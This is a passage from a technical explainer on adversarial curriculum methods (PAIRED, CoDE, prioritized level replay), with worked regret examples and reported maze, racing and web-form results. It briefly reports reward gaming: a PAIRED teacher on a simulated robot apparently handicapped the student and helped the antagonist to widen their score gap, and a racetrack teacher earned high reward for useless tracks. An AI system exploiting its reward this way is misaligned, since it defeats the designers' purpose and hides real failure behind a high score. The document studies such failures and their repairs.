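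The maze reward breaks the first condition, which can cause problems. In an invented example, policy X reaches every reachable goal but once takes 240 steps to reach a goal 10 steps away. It gets 0.136 where 0.964 was possible, a regret of 0.828. Policy Y takes nearly the shortest route in every maze except one, where the shortest route is 70 steps and Y fails, for a regret of 0.748. Minimax regret therefore selects Y, although X never fails.

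A designer could fix this by making speed matter less. If the reward for success were 1 − 0.4 × (M/T), successes would earn between 0.6 and nearly 1, so even the slowest would earn 0.6 more than a failure. X's regret would fall to about 0.37 and Y's would rise to about 0.89, so the rule would choose X. Any multiplier below 0.5 satisfies the condition if there is no discounting. However, the teacher would have less incentive to begin with easy levels, because the best returns for goals at 10 and 60 steps would be 0.98 and 0.90, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 under the original reward.

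The third condition fails if two levels look identical to the student but need different actions, because no single policy can then succeed on both. The proof also treats each policy as either succeeding or failing on a level. A policy that acts partly at random might succeed 95% of the time, and its expected regret could then be too small for the theorem to rule it out.

### Theorem 2: what equilibrium guarantees

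By Theorem 2, the student's policy in the three-player game is a minimax regret policy if the student, antagonist and teacher are at a Nash equilibrium and the teacher and antagonist are jointly a best response to the student. The second condition means that the teacher and antagonist couldn't get a higher relative regret even if both changed their policies at the same time.

To prove this, Dennis and colleagues treat the teacher and antagonist as one player whose gain is always the student's loss, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum. Let v be the relative regret at equilibrium. No combination of level and antagonist gives more than v against the student's equilibrium policy, so that policy's largest regret is v. The student can't do better by switching, so any other policy would have a regret of at least v against the same teacher and antagonist, and its largest regret can't be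 below v.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium isn't enough, because it only rules out profitable changes by one player at a time. Suppose the teacher builds only simple corridors, where both agents get the best possible return, and neither agent can solve a winding maze. If the teacher alone switches to winding mazes, both agents score zero and the teacher gains nothing. If the antagonist alone learns to solve winding mazes, it gains nothing because none appear. The student can't improve on its return in corridors. All three are therefore at equilibrium, even though the student would fail a solvable maze. The teacher and antagonist could earn a large regret by changing together.

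Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can still prove that at any Nash equilibrium the student scores at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student could always copy the antagonist's policy and bring relative regret to zero, so relative regret can't be positive at equilibrium. The teacher would switch to any level with higher relative regret, so it can't be positive on any other level either. This result is less useful when the antagonist is weak. In the corridor example, it holds because both agents score zero on the winding maze. The researchers suggest that a stronger antagonist should produce a better student.

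The PAIRED paper tested two ways of getting a stronger antagonist, because a fixed one might stop improving and limit how difficult the levels became. One used a population of agents that each attempted every level once, and estimated regret as the best return in the population minus the average. This version also drew the teacher from a population. The other version, Flexible PAIRED, had one teacher and two agents, and whichever agent did better on a level served as the antagonist.

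Students from both versions solved shorter mazes than the original PAIRED students. In the transfer tests, they did better than minimax and domain randomization students but worse than the original PAIRED students. Dennis and colleagues think this is because a teacher can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

That is plausible, but the new versions changed the teacher's reward as well. With two agents that score a and b, the best return minus the average is |a − b|/2. The teacher gets this reward no matter which agent wins, so the reward doesn't favor environments that expose the weaknesses of one particular student. An experiment that kept the reward formula and changed only the coordination would have been a better test.

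### The maze and hopper results

In the mazes, PAIRED's teachers behaved as the theory predicts. They began with few walls and short routes, then gradually added walls and lengthened the routes.

PAIRED students solved the labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the maze in 18%, well ahead of students trained by the other methods. They also had a large lead on a grid divided into 16 rooms. Dennis and colleagues think the PAIRED students did well because the walls they saw in training looked like parts of a maze, although the teacher had no description of a maze to work from.

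Five students made ten attempts each, so these percentages are 20 successes on the labyrinth and 9 on the maze. A single student that nearly always succeeded could account for the whole maze result, so the exact percentages mean little. The lead over the other methods is more convincing because it appears on all three hard layouts. Jaques and Dennis write that only PAIRED could occasionally solve the labyrinth and the maze, but the minimax students solved the labyrinth in 10% of their attempts.

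On the one-legged hopper, the teacher applied the same torques to the student and the antagonist. It would get no reward for torques that made both fall over at once, which would explain why the task stayed feasible even at full strength. PAIRED students also coped better with changes in mass and friction than minimax students did.

These results are from 2020. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the best methods since then selected and altered levels, and that PAIRED tended to do worse in practice than its theory suggests. They made several changes to PAIRED's training, after which it matched or beat those methods.

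### Doubts about the antagonist and the equilibrium

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers found the proofs by Dennis and colleagues unclear. One of them also argued that the antagonist would give "systematically incorrect" estimates of regret, since there is little reason to expect it to be better than the student, and wanted an analysis of how the two agents affect each other as they learn. The other asked how often the teacher and antagonist coordinate, as Theorem 2 requires. The remaining two reviewers did not dispute the theory's correctness. One called the use of an antagonist to keep levels achievable "profound", and the other wanted a discussion of cases where the method doesn't apply.

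Two reviewers raised their scores after Dennis and colleagues replied, and the conference's summary of the reviews said the reply dealt well with the concerns. The researchers presented the work as a talk in December 2020.

The objection about incorrect estimates still stands. The final paper compares several regret estimates with one another, but not with true regret, which a shortest-path search could have computed for the mazes. The question about coordination also remained open. The experiments with changing antagonists suggest that coordination helps, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary PAIRED.

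Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, question whether training reaches an equilibrium. The proofs treat the game as a table of payoffs with a finite list of deterministic policies, but PAIRED trains neural networks that act partly at random, changing their weights a little at a time. Monette and colleagues argue that such a system is unlikely to converge to a Nash equilibrium. They add that the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, which Dennis and colleagues cite in their proof, does not hold for networks of this kind. This mainly calls into question whether an equilibrium exists. If the players did reach one that met the joint condition, the argument with v above would still apply.

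In their alternative, the teacher chooses from a fixed set of levels instead of building them from scratch. It assigns each level a probability and raises the probabilities of levels with high scores, such as high regret. A bonus for spreading the probabilities keeps the teacher from settling on one level and ensures that exactly one set of probabilities is best against any given student. If the teacher's learning rate is much higher than the student's, and some technical assumptions hold, training provably reaches a point where neither side can gain much from a small change. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, which also rules out gains from large changes. The method did better than earlier ones in two of three test environments, though the researchers dropped some of the proof's assumptions in those experiments because keeping them hurt performance.

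## PAIRED on racetracks and web pages: trivial levels and a stalled antagonist

PAIRED's guarantees apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. When researchers extended the method from small mazes to racetracks and web pages, training stalled well before reaching one. On racetracks, the teacher settled on plain round circuits that the student never learned to drive. On web pages, neither the student nor the antagonist did well enough to give the teacher a usable reward.

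### Measuring the student against another learner

Relative regret compares the student with a second network that is still learning, so the teacher can raise its reward by finding levels on which the two networks happen to differ. The returns below are invented, for a racing game in which a perfect lap earns about 900.

| Track | Best return | Antagonist's return | Student's return | True regret | Relative regret |
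|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain round track | 900 | 850 | 250 | 650 | 600 |
| Gentle bends | 880 | 600 | 200 | 680 | 400 |
| Hairpins | 850 | 150 | 100 | 750 | 50 |

A teacher with access to true regret would choose tracks with hairpins. PAIRED's teacher gets almost no reward for those tracks because both agents drive badly on them, and its reward increases as the tracks get simpler.

The round track is a reasonable first choice, since a student that can't drive in a circle has a lot to learn from it. If the student raised its return there to 850, relative regret would fall to zero and the teacher would move on to the gentle bends. The scheme breaks down if the student keeps failing on the round track, because the teacher keeps getting a reward of 600 for choosing it.

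### The CarRacing breakdown

Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem with CarRacing, a driving game viewed from above. The teacher picks 12 control points, one at a time, from a 10 by 10 grid, and the simulator turns them into a closed loop of road. The agent sees a 96 by 96 pixel image and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Unlike in the maze, the agent is rewarded for partial progress. It earns 1000/L for each new segment of road it drives over, where L is the total number of segments, and loses 0.1 per time step.

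Mediratta and colleagues report that the complexity of the tracks fell sharply after about 2 million steps, and that the student's average return on them stayed below the antagonist's throughout training. After 5 million steps (40 million simulator steps, since each action is repeated eight times), the student still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

The researchers then tested the students on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to describe with 12 control points. PAIRED students averaged a return of 26, while students trained on random tracks averaged 341. On nine of the circuits, the PAIRED average was negative, meaning the time penalty exceeded what the car earned by covering road. The PAIRED students could no longer drive the game's simpler original tracks either.

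The two papers report the same PAIRED scores and error margins for every circuit, so they almost certainly describe the same ten runs. The second paper therefore adds a diagnosis but isn't an independent replication.

### Why the student did not recover

The teacher has no incentive to leave the round tracks while the gap persists, because a harder track that both agents drive badly would give it less reward. Only the student can change this, by learning to drive the round tracks. The antagonist learned to do so with the same algorithm on the same tracks, so it was clearly possible, but the student's return levelled off. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that an agent can fail to learn anything after the wrong sequence of early tasks.

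This outcome doesn't contradict the theorems about PAIRED. The student could have gained by copying the antagonist, so the three networks were not at an equilibrium.

Neither paper isolates what went wrong inside the student's network. Driving gives frequent rewards, so a lack of feedback is an unlikely cause. More likely, the student settled into a poor way of driving early and then rarely tried anything else, which would fit the results of the repairs described below.

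### A teacher that treats the two agents differently

On a racetrack, the student and the antagonist face the same level because the teacher finishes the track before either drives. A teacher that can change the level during an attempt can also widen the gap in their performance by giving them different conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED on a simulated robot. The teacher altered a joint's resistance while the robot moved. It appeared to apply stronger forces to the student and make the task easier for the antagonist, and training failed.

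The researchers never established how the teacher told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's current state revealed which agent was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the teacher could recognise, since it too benefited from a wider gap between the scores. Whatever the mechanism, the agents were no longer attempting the same task, so the difference between their scores no longer estimated regret. In the published hopper experiment, the teacher's only input was the time step, which would have prevented it from telling the agents apart.

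### Entropy collapse

PAIRED also struggled in the mazes that Mediratta and colleagues used, but for another reason. The teacher's policy gives each possible action a probability, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how varied its choices are:

H = −Σ p log p

A teacher's entropy is 0 if it always picks the same tile and about 5.1 (using natural logarithms) if it picks evenly among the maze's 169 free tiles. In the maze runs, the teacher's entropy collapsed before training ended, which means it had settled on a narrow set of designs.

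The teacher is hard to train. Mediratta and colleagues count more than 169 parameters in a maze, and the teacher has to set all of them before it receives one reward for the whole design. If that reward is higher than expected, the update makes every choice in the maze more likely, including walls that neither agent went near. Both agents also keep changing, so the same maze may earn a different reward later. The teacher can easily commit to designs that did well early on by luck and then rarely try alternatives.

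The mazes it settled on were often nearly empty, perhaps partly because placing a wall on an occupied tile does nothing. A teacher that keeps choosing the same few tiles therefore leaves most of the grid open. Students got little practice at navigation from such mazes.

With 25 walls available, both agents did about equally well in these sparse mazes, so the teacher received very little reward. Because it scored poorly on its own objective, it was not degenerate in the strict sense, and better optimisation should help. The racetrack teacher, by contrast, received a high reward for tracks that taught the student nothing.

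### Three repairs

Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes to PAIRED.

The **entropy bonus** gives the teacher and both agents an extra reward of c × H for keeping their choices varied. Jiang and colleagues had set c to zero for PAIRED. They had chosen the driving agents' settings by training on random tracks, where an entropy bonus tended to hurt performance. This was reasonable for random tracks but may have suited PAIRED badly, because a PAIRED student can't rely on the teacher to provide varied tracks. In the repaired version for racing, c was 0.05 for the agents and 0.1 for the teacher.

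**Behaviour cloning.** The antagonist can already drive the tracks on which the student fails, so it can serve as a demonstrator. At regular intervals, the student's training loss gains a penalty for acting differently from the antagonist:

loss = ordinary loss + k × Σ π_A(a | o) log [π_A(a | o) / π_S(a | o)]

π_A and π_S are the antagonist's and the student's policies, k sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over actions a. If the antagonist turns left at some junction with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while the student does the reverse, the sum is about 1.76. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the antagonist's. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student.

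The version with an evolutionary teacher has no teacher network. It makes random edits to stored levels and keeps those with high relative regret. The procedure comes from ACCEL, which instead scores levels using only the student's play.

The table shows average returns on the Formula One circuits and the share of successful attempts on 12 test mazes. The last row gives the best competing method in each case, which selects or edits random levels.

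| Version | Formula One circuits | Mazes, after training with 25 walls | Mazes, after training with 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| One-way cloning and entropy bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best competing method | 531 | 64% | 61% |

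The entropy bonus is the only change that helped by itself in all three settings. In racing, it was enough to prevent the collapse into round tracks. But both the agents and the teacher received it, so the results don't show whether the student needed more exploration, the teacher needed more variety, or both.

Cloning is much less predictable. Two-way cloning with the entropy bonus gave the best racing result and produced tracks with sharper turns. But in mazes with 0 to 60 walls, two-way cloning alone halved PAIRED's already low score. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist has nothing to gain from copying the student when both do equally well. Cloning may also weaken the teacher, because making the agents more alike shrinks the difference that the teacher is rewarded for.

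This comparison calls for some caution. Mediratta and colleagues searched over many more settings for the repaired versions than Jiang and colleagues had for plain PAIRED. They also chose the settings partly by performance on three of the 20 circuits and three of the 12 mazes used in the final test. The overlap hardly matters for racing, where leaving out those three circuits changes the best version's average from 641 to 639. The maze runs lasted 250 million steps, against 3 billion in the original PAIRED experiments, so they are better evidence of how fast PAIRED learns than of how well it would eventually perform.

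Students trained by the evolutionary teacher on levels with 0 to 60 walls solved 50% of their attempts at the test mazes, about the same as with the entropy bonus. In a later experiment with ten random seeds, adding one-way cloning to the evolutionary teacher raised this to 79%, slightly ahead of ACCEL's 75%. But ACCEL had scored 61% in the earlier comparison with five seeds, a difference of 14 points between experiments, so a four-point lead means little.

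Results were mixed on BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot that POET also used. With the evolutionary teacher alone, students did better than with PAIRED but worse than with ACCEL. With all three repairs, they did better than ACCEL's students on courses with gaps or stumps, but worse on stairs and rough ground. They also needed less training to do well on the standard "hardcore" course, which mixes obstacles.

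The repairs made a learned teacher competitive, but no single recipe worked everywhere. In 2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* still reported that learned teachers produced less varied levels, even with a high entropy bonus, and tended to perform worse than methods that replay random levels.

### A stalled antagonist on web pages

In racing, the antagonist learned and the student didn't, but the antagonist can also be the one that stops improving. Relative regret only pushes the student to match the antagonist, so the curriculum then stops too. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, when they used PAIRED to train agents to fill in online forms.

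Their teacher builds websites from 40 ready-made components, such as text boxes, menus and product carousels. The agent has to use 26 of these, called active components, to complete the task. Adding a "First Name" box, for example, also adds a first name to the agent's instructions. The other 14 are distractions or lead to other pages. At each step, the agent chooses an element on the page and what information to enter there. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, plus a share of a further point for each correct entry and a small penalty per step.

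Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site whose home page has many elements but only one button that leads to the user's account. Two inexperienced agents will mostly click the wrong elements and collect almost the same negative return. Relative regret is then close to zero, which gives the teacher no signal that a simpler page would have been more useful.

Gur and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed roles, as in Flexible PAIRED, and rewarded the teacher with half the difference between the better and the worse return. Suppose the original antagonist is stuck at a return of 0.2 and the student has reached 0.6. With fixed roles, relative regret is −0.4, so the teacher would be penalized for building such a site. With flexible roles, the teacher receives a reward of 0.2. Training can continue as long as either agent outperforms the other.

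This formula also rewards the teacher when the agents are equally good. Suppose each agent tries a website once and completes it with probability p. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the teacher gets 1 if exactly one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.18 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when p is 0 or 1. With fixed roles, the expected reward would be zero for every p. The flexible version therefore steers the teacher towards tasks of medium difficulty, although its reward in this case reflects chance rather than regret.

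That may explain why flexible roles helped here but not in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, where PAIRED was already getting a useful signal. Mediratta and colleagues also found them unhelpful in mazes. With their evolutionary teacher, students solved mazes in 36% of attempts under flexible roles and 50% under fixed ones. Flexible roles probably wouldn't have helped the racing student either, since both formulas reward the teacher for a round track that only one agent can drive.

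### Giving the teacher a budget

Choosing the better agent doesn't help when both agents nearly always fail. Gur and colleagues therefore added a rule that ties the size of a website to the agents' performance. At each turn the teacher can add a component or choose "skip", which adds nothing. The extra term, which training makes as small as possible, is

R × Σ log P(skip)

where R is the better agent's return and the sum runs over the teacher's turns. Take ten turns. If the teacher skips with probability 0.5 each time, the sum is about −6.9, and if it skips with probability 0.1, the sum is about −23. When R is 0.8, the term is −5.5 for the frequent skipper and −18.4 for the other, so the teacher moves towards fewer skips and larger websites. When R is −0.8, both signs flip and the teacher moves towards smaller ones.

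Plain PAIRED failed to learn in these experiments. Making the roles flexible improved results considerably, and adding the budget improved both versions. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on test websites they had not seen in training. About 60% of the components were active at the start, and the share rose as the agents improved. The agents kept up with the increase, whereas agents trained on a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty got worse once the websites became too hard for them.

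### The later work on web forms

In *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) identified a case in which even exact regret fails. If the teacher can build only solvable tasks and success always earns 1, however long it takes, then every task has the same best return. A teacher that maximises regret then acts like a minimax teacher and makes every task as hard as it can.

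In one example, the agent has to reach the far end of a chain of states. In the simplest version, a beginner that moves the right way with probability p reaches the end of a chain of length N with probability p^N. For p = 0.5, that is about 3% for 5 steps and about one in a million for 20. Regret is highest on the longest chain, but the beginner could learn only from a short one. Estimating regret with a second agent fails differently. If both agents are beginners, neither reaches the end of a long chain, so the teacher gets zero reward.

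The web tasks fit this description only roughly, because the per-step penalty slightly lowers the best return on longer tasks. But the penalty was small, so it gave the teacher little incentive to start with easy websites.

The new method, CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), combines two rewards for the teacher. One is the average return of the best agent in a population minus the average of the whole population. The other is a difficulty reward,

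(1 if the best agent succeeds, −1 if it fails) × N / N_max

where N is the number of components on the site, N_max is the most that the teacher can use, and thresholds on the agent's return define success and failure. A site with 20 out of a possible 50 components earns 0.4 if the best agent succeeds and costs 0.4 if it fails. In practice, the program used the probability of skipping in place of N, as in the earlier work.

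To keep the comparison with PAIRED fair, the researchers gave CoDE a population of just two agents. Success rates on unseen test sites were:

| Task | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 20% | 92% |
| Enter an address | 8% | 98% |
| Enter payment details | 16% | 93% |
| Shop | 6% | 95% |
| Book a flight | 20% | 95% |

CoDE also solved 45% of tasks in a grid world with keys, doors, balls and boxes, compared with 16% for PAIRED. Rewards there were so rare that often no agent earned any, which made relative regret zero.

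Most of the improvement came from the difficulty reward. It was enough by itself for easier tasks such as entering payment details, but harder tasks also needed the regret term. The difficulty reward requires careful tuning. Raising the threshold for success from −0.2 to 0.2 cut the success rate on flight booking from 87% to 10%, because the teacher then added components only when the agents were doing very well. Gur and colleagues write that CoDE still beat the other methods under different thresholds, but 10% is below PAIRED's 20% on that task.

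Giving each agent more attempts per website also tended to hurt performance. With one choice of weights, success at flight booking fell from 85% with four attempts to 34% with six. One possible explanation, which the researchers don't test, is that chance differences between the agents were helping the teacher find tasks of middling difficulty, and averaging over more attempts removes those differences.

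The difficulty reward relies on a person knowing that more components make a task harder, but UED was meant for designers who have no such measure. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty isn't always easy to calculate, and their early tests suggest that the budget doesn't suit tasks without a goal state.

They also trained agents on 3,500 components collected from 200 real websites and tested them on held-out real sites. The agents succeeded much less often than on the artificial sites, with rates of 44% to 63% for logging in, depending on difficulty, and 9% to 23% for entering payment details. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the mix of components, most of which were fields for usernames, passwords and addresses. They report no results for PAIRED on the real sites, so the large lead over it was measured only on the artificial ones.

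## Prioritized level replay: selecting random levels instead of building them

In prioritized level replay, a random generator produces the levels, the student tries them, and a simple program picks the ones worth playing again. This avoids training a network to build levels, as PAIRED does, which caused much of the trouble on racetracks and web pages. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed the method at about the same time as PAIRED appeared. At first it was only a way to learn more from a fixed set of video game levels, but it later beat PAIRED in the mazes.

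### The replay loop

The program keeps a buffer, which is a list of levels the student has already played. Each level in it has a score, an estimate of how much the student could still learn there. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program decides at random whether the student will play a new level or an old one.
2. It takes a new level from the generator, or draws an old one from the buffer.
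3. The student plays the level and trains on the result.
4. The program computes the level's score from that attempt and notes the time.
5. If the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one least likely to come up for replay, provided the new level has the higher score.

The chance of replaying a given level depends on its score and on how stale that score is:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(level) + ρ × P_stale(level)

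P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1 and a smaller β favours the top of the ranking more strongly. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the student last played the level. Here are three invented levels with β and ρ both set to 0.3:

| Level | Rank | Episodes since last played | P_score | P_stale | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
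| A | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The program replays level C more often than level B, despite C's lower score, because C's score is older. Scores go out of date as the student changes, and only a replay can update them. The staleness term also offsets a very steep ranking. Even with 4,000 levels in the buffer, these settings would give the top level about 61% of replays until its score changed. In the original experiments, replay helped only when the program used both terms.

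Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the 16 video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had built to study overfitting, with 200 training levels per game. Replay raised the average return on new levels by 28% compared with choosing training levels uniformly at random. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the games. In BigFish the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in the maze game it stayed at 5.5.

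"Prioritized Level Replay" also reports three runs on grid puzzles with obstructed doors. Agents that replayed 6,000 levels did better on new levels than agents that sampled evenly from all of the roughly 4 billion available. The method had no information about difficulty, but the levels it chose got harder as training went on. On this task, it needed about 4,000 updates to find a useful order.

The loop has changed little since then. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark on four-legged robots, uses a buffer of 4,000 levels with β and ρ both set to 0.3. Mitsides and colleagues use the same replay rule for levels that a language model writes as programs.

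### Why a selector avoids the teacher's collapses

Once a PAIRED teacher has converged on nearly empty mazes or round racetracks, it produces nothing else. The random generator in prioritized level replay isn't trained, so it keeps producing new levels of every kind it can make, even if the program chooses badly which stored levels to replay.

The selector also reacts faster than PAIRED's teacher, which changes its behavior through many small updates. In replay, one attempt is enough to change a level's score, so a level that the student has mastered soon drops down the ranking. And without an antagonist, the selector can't earn a reward by finding levels that merely suit one agent better than the other.

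Prioritized level replay also takes less time to train than PAIRED. In the maze experiments described below, 250 million steps of training took about 40 hours with random levels, 100 hours with replay and 160 hours with PAIRED.

A selector can still go wrong if its scores stay high however much the student practises, because the same few levels will keep ranking highest. Jiang and colleagues therefore advise using scores that fall as the student revisits a level. They also tried always replaying the highest-scoring level, which tended to work worse than sampling by rank.

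### Scoring a level from the student's own play

Most of these scores come from errors in the value function V, the student's prediction of its remaining return. At each step t, the temporal-difference error compares two successive predictions, allowing for any reward r in between:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

It is positive when things turn out better than the student predicted. Adding up the errors from step t onwards, with later ones counting for less, gives

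A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. PPO already computes A_t, so the scores cost almost nothing extra. The three main ones, each averaged over the steps of an attempt, are:

- **Value loss**, the average of |A_t|. The original method used this one, on the reasoning that a large error in either direction means there is something to learn.
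- **Positive value loss**, the average of max(A_t, 0), which ignores steps where the student had predicted too much.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)**, the average of R_max − V(s_t), where R_max is the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level.

Jiang and colleagues introduced the last two in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, as closer approximations of regret.

In a hypothetical example, an attempt lasts four steps and ends with a reward of 0.7, while the student got 0.9 on an earlier attempt. With γ and λ both set to 1, A_t is the final return minus the prediction.

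| Step | V | δ | A | Size of A | Positive part of A | R_max − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.225 |

MaxMC is the highest of the three because it takes the student's earlier, better attempt into account, while positive value loss uses only the latest attempt.

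The next table applies the same formulas to levels where the student's prediction stays constant throughout the attempt. The best possible return on the solvable levels is 0.91.

| Level | V | Value loss | Positive value loss | MaxMC | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, student still hopeful | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Sealed, student expects nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
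| Solved once for 0.8, usually failed, failed again now | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| Always solved slowly, for 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

A sealed maze can get a high value loss at first, but only until the student learns to expect failure there. All three scores are then zero, and higher-scoring levels replace the maze in the buffer. Replay thus avoids impossible levels without any proof of which levels are possible.

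The same mechanism makes the selector overlook solvable levels that the student has never solved. The student's record on such a level is the same as on a sealed one, although the solvable level has the largest regret in the table. PAIRED's antagonist could reveal the difference by solving the level, but the selector has to wait until practice elsewhere lets the student succeed there or on a similar new level. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage. On levels at the edge of the student's ability, returns keep changing and prediction errors stay high, while hopeless levels produce steady failure. Replay should therefore shift to harder levels as the student improves.

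The scores also miss the problem in the last row, where a student always takes the same slow route. The student predicts its return correctly and has never done better, so no score shows that a faster route exists. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that positive value loss is highly biased because it depends on the student's current policy. MaxMC removes some of the bias, but only if the student has done better before.

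On a racetrack, the car collects rewards all the way round, so after half a lap V predicts only the rewards from the other half. Comparing that with R_max, which covers the whole lap, would make the car seem to drive badly on every level. For such tasks, Jiang and colleagues therefore compare R_max only with the prediction at the start.

In their tuning, MaxMC worked better for the mazes and positive value loss worked better for racing. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* compared the two on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and MaxMC did significantly better, though the paper acknowledges that positive value loss may have needed more tuning. It also cites evidence from robot navigation that both scores track the student's success rate more closely than its regret. *PACE* (2026) keeps the replay loop but doesn't use value predictions. It scores a level by how much a trial update on that level changes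 the student's weights.

### Two teachers and one student

Prioritized level replay originally had no theory comparable to PAIRED's. Jiang and colleagues supplied one, dual curriculum design, which treats replay as a game with two teachers. The generator produces new levels, and the curator chooses among existing ones. Prioritized level replay pairs a curator with a random generator. PAIRED has only a regret-maximising generator, and domain randomization has only a random one.

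Suppose the curator picks the level with probability p and the generator with probability 1 − p. The student then maximises

p × (return on the curator's levels) + (1 − p) × (return on the generator's levels)

By their theorem, a Nash equilibrium of this three-player game is also nearly an equilibrium of the simpler game between the student and the curator alone. In that game, neither player could gain more than 2B(1 − p) by changing strategy, where B is the largest difference between the two teachers' payoffs and p is the curator's share. The bound therefore shrinks as the curator's share grows.

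Now let the curator maximise regret and the generator choose at random. Write W for the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, and R* for the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can have. Corollary 1 of the paper puts the student's policy within 2W(1 − p) of the optimum, but the formula printed there is

worst-case regret ≥ R* − 2W(1 − p)

This is true of every policy, good or bad, because no policy's worst-case regret can be below R*. The proof and the surrounding text call for an upper bound instead:

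worst-case regret ≤ R* + 2W(1 − p)

Jiang repeats the printed formula in his thesis, but he explains there that the approximation becomes exact when the share of random levels reaches zero, which also fits the upper bound.

The corrected bound follows from a short argument. Suppose the student's return on the curator's levels is d lower than it would be under a minimax regret policy. Switching to that policy would gain the student p × d on those levels and lose it at most (1 − p) × W on the random ones. At equilibrium, switching can't raise the student's expected return, so d is at most W(1 − p)/p. Since the curator picks the levels with the highest regret, the student's worst-case regret is at most R* + W(1 − p)/p. When p is at least one half, this is at least as tight as the corrected bound. When p is below one half, the corrected bound holds automatically, because 2W(1 − p) is larger than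 W and no regret can exceed W.

The bound is therefore uninformative unless the curator chooses more than half of the levels. In the maze, where W is about 1, a share of 95% keeps the worst-case regret within 0.1 of the optimum. The 50% share that Jiang and colleagues used in their experiments gives a bound of 1, which is the whole range of returns.

Random levels can do real harm at that share. The paper's proof includes an example, shown here with particular numbers. There are two special levels and a large number of ordinary ones, and the student has four policies to choose from:

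| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| T2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A student minimises its worst-case regret by tossing a coin between S1 and S2. It then averages 0.5 on each special level, for a worst-case regret of 0.5. Now suppose a curator uses the two special levels for half of all episodes, picking each equally often, and random levels for the other half. S1 and S2 now average about 0.25 over all episodes, while T1 and T2 average 0.3. A student that maximises its return will therefore toss a coin between T1 and T2. It then averages only 0.3 on each special level, so its worst-case regret rises to 0.7.

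### Robust replay

The theory suggests that the student should stop training on new levels. In robust prioritized level replay, the student still plays each new level so that the program can score it, but only replayed levels change the student's weights. All the training then happens on levels that the curator chose, so p is effectively 1 and the gap in the bound disappears. If half of the episodes are replays, the student trains on half as much data as before.

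The guarantee assumes an idealised curator that always picks the level with the highest exact regret among all possible levels. In practice, the curator uses an estimate of regret and chooses from a few thousand levels. As with PAIRED, training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

REPAIRED combines replay with PAIRED. PAIRED's teacher replaces the random generator and is still rewarded with the relative regret on the levels it builds. The student and the antagonist each train only on levels replayed from their own buffer. Since the teacher that builds levels and the one that replays them both maximise regret, the student's policy at an equilibrium is a minimax regret policy, again in the ideal case.

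### Mazes and Formula One circuits

Jiang and colleagues trained ten students per method for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls, then gave each student ten attempts at each of eight new mazes. Both versions of replay used the newer scores, so they differ only in whether the student trains on new levels. The table below shows solved rates, rounded to the nearest 10% as in the paper, and average returns on the 20 Formula One circuits from their racing experiment.

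| Method | Labyrinth | Hand-designed maze | Average of eight mazes | Average return on circuits |
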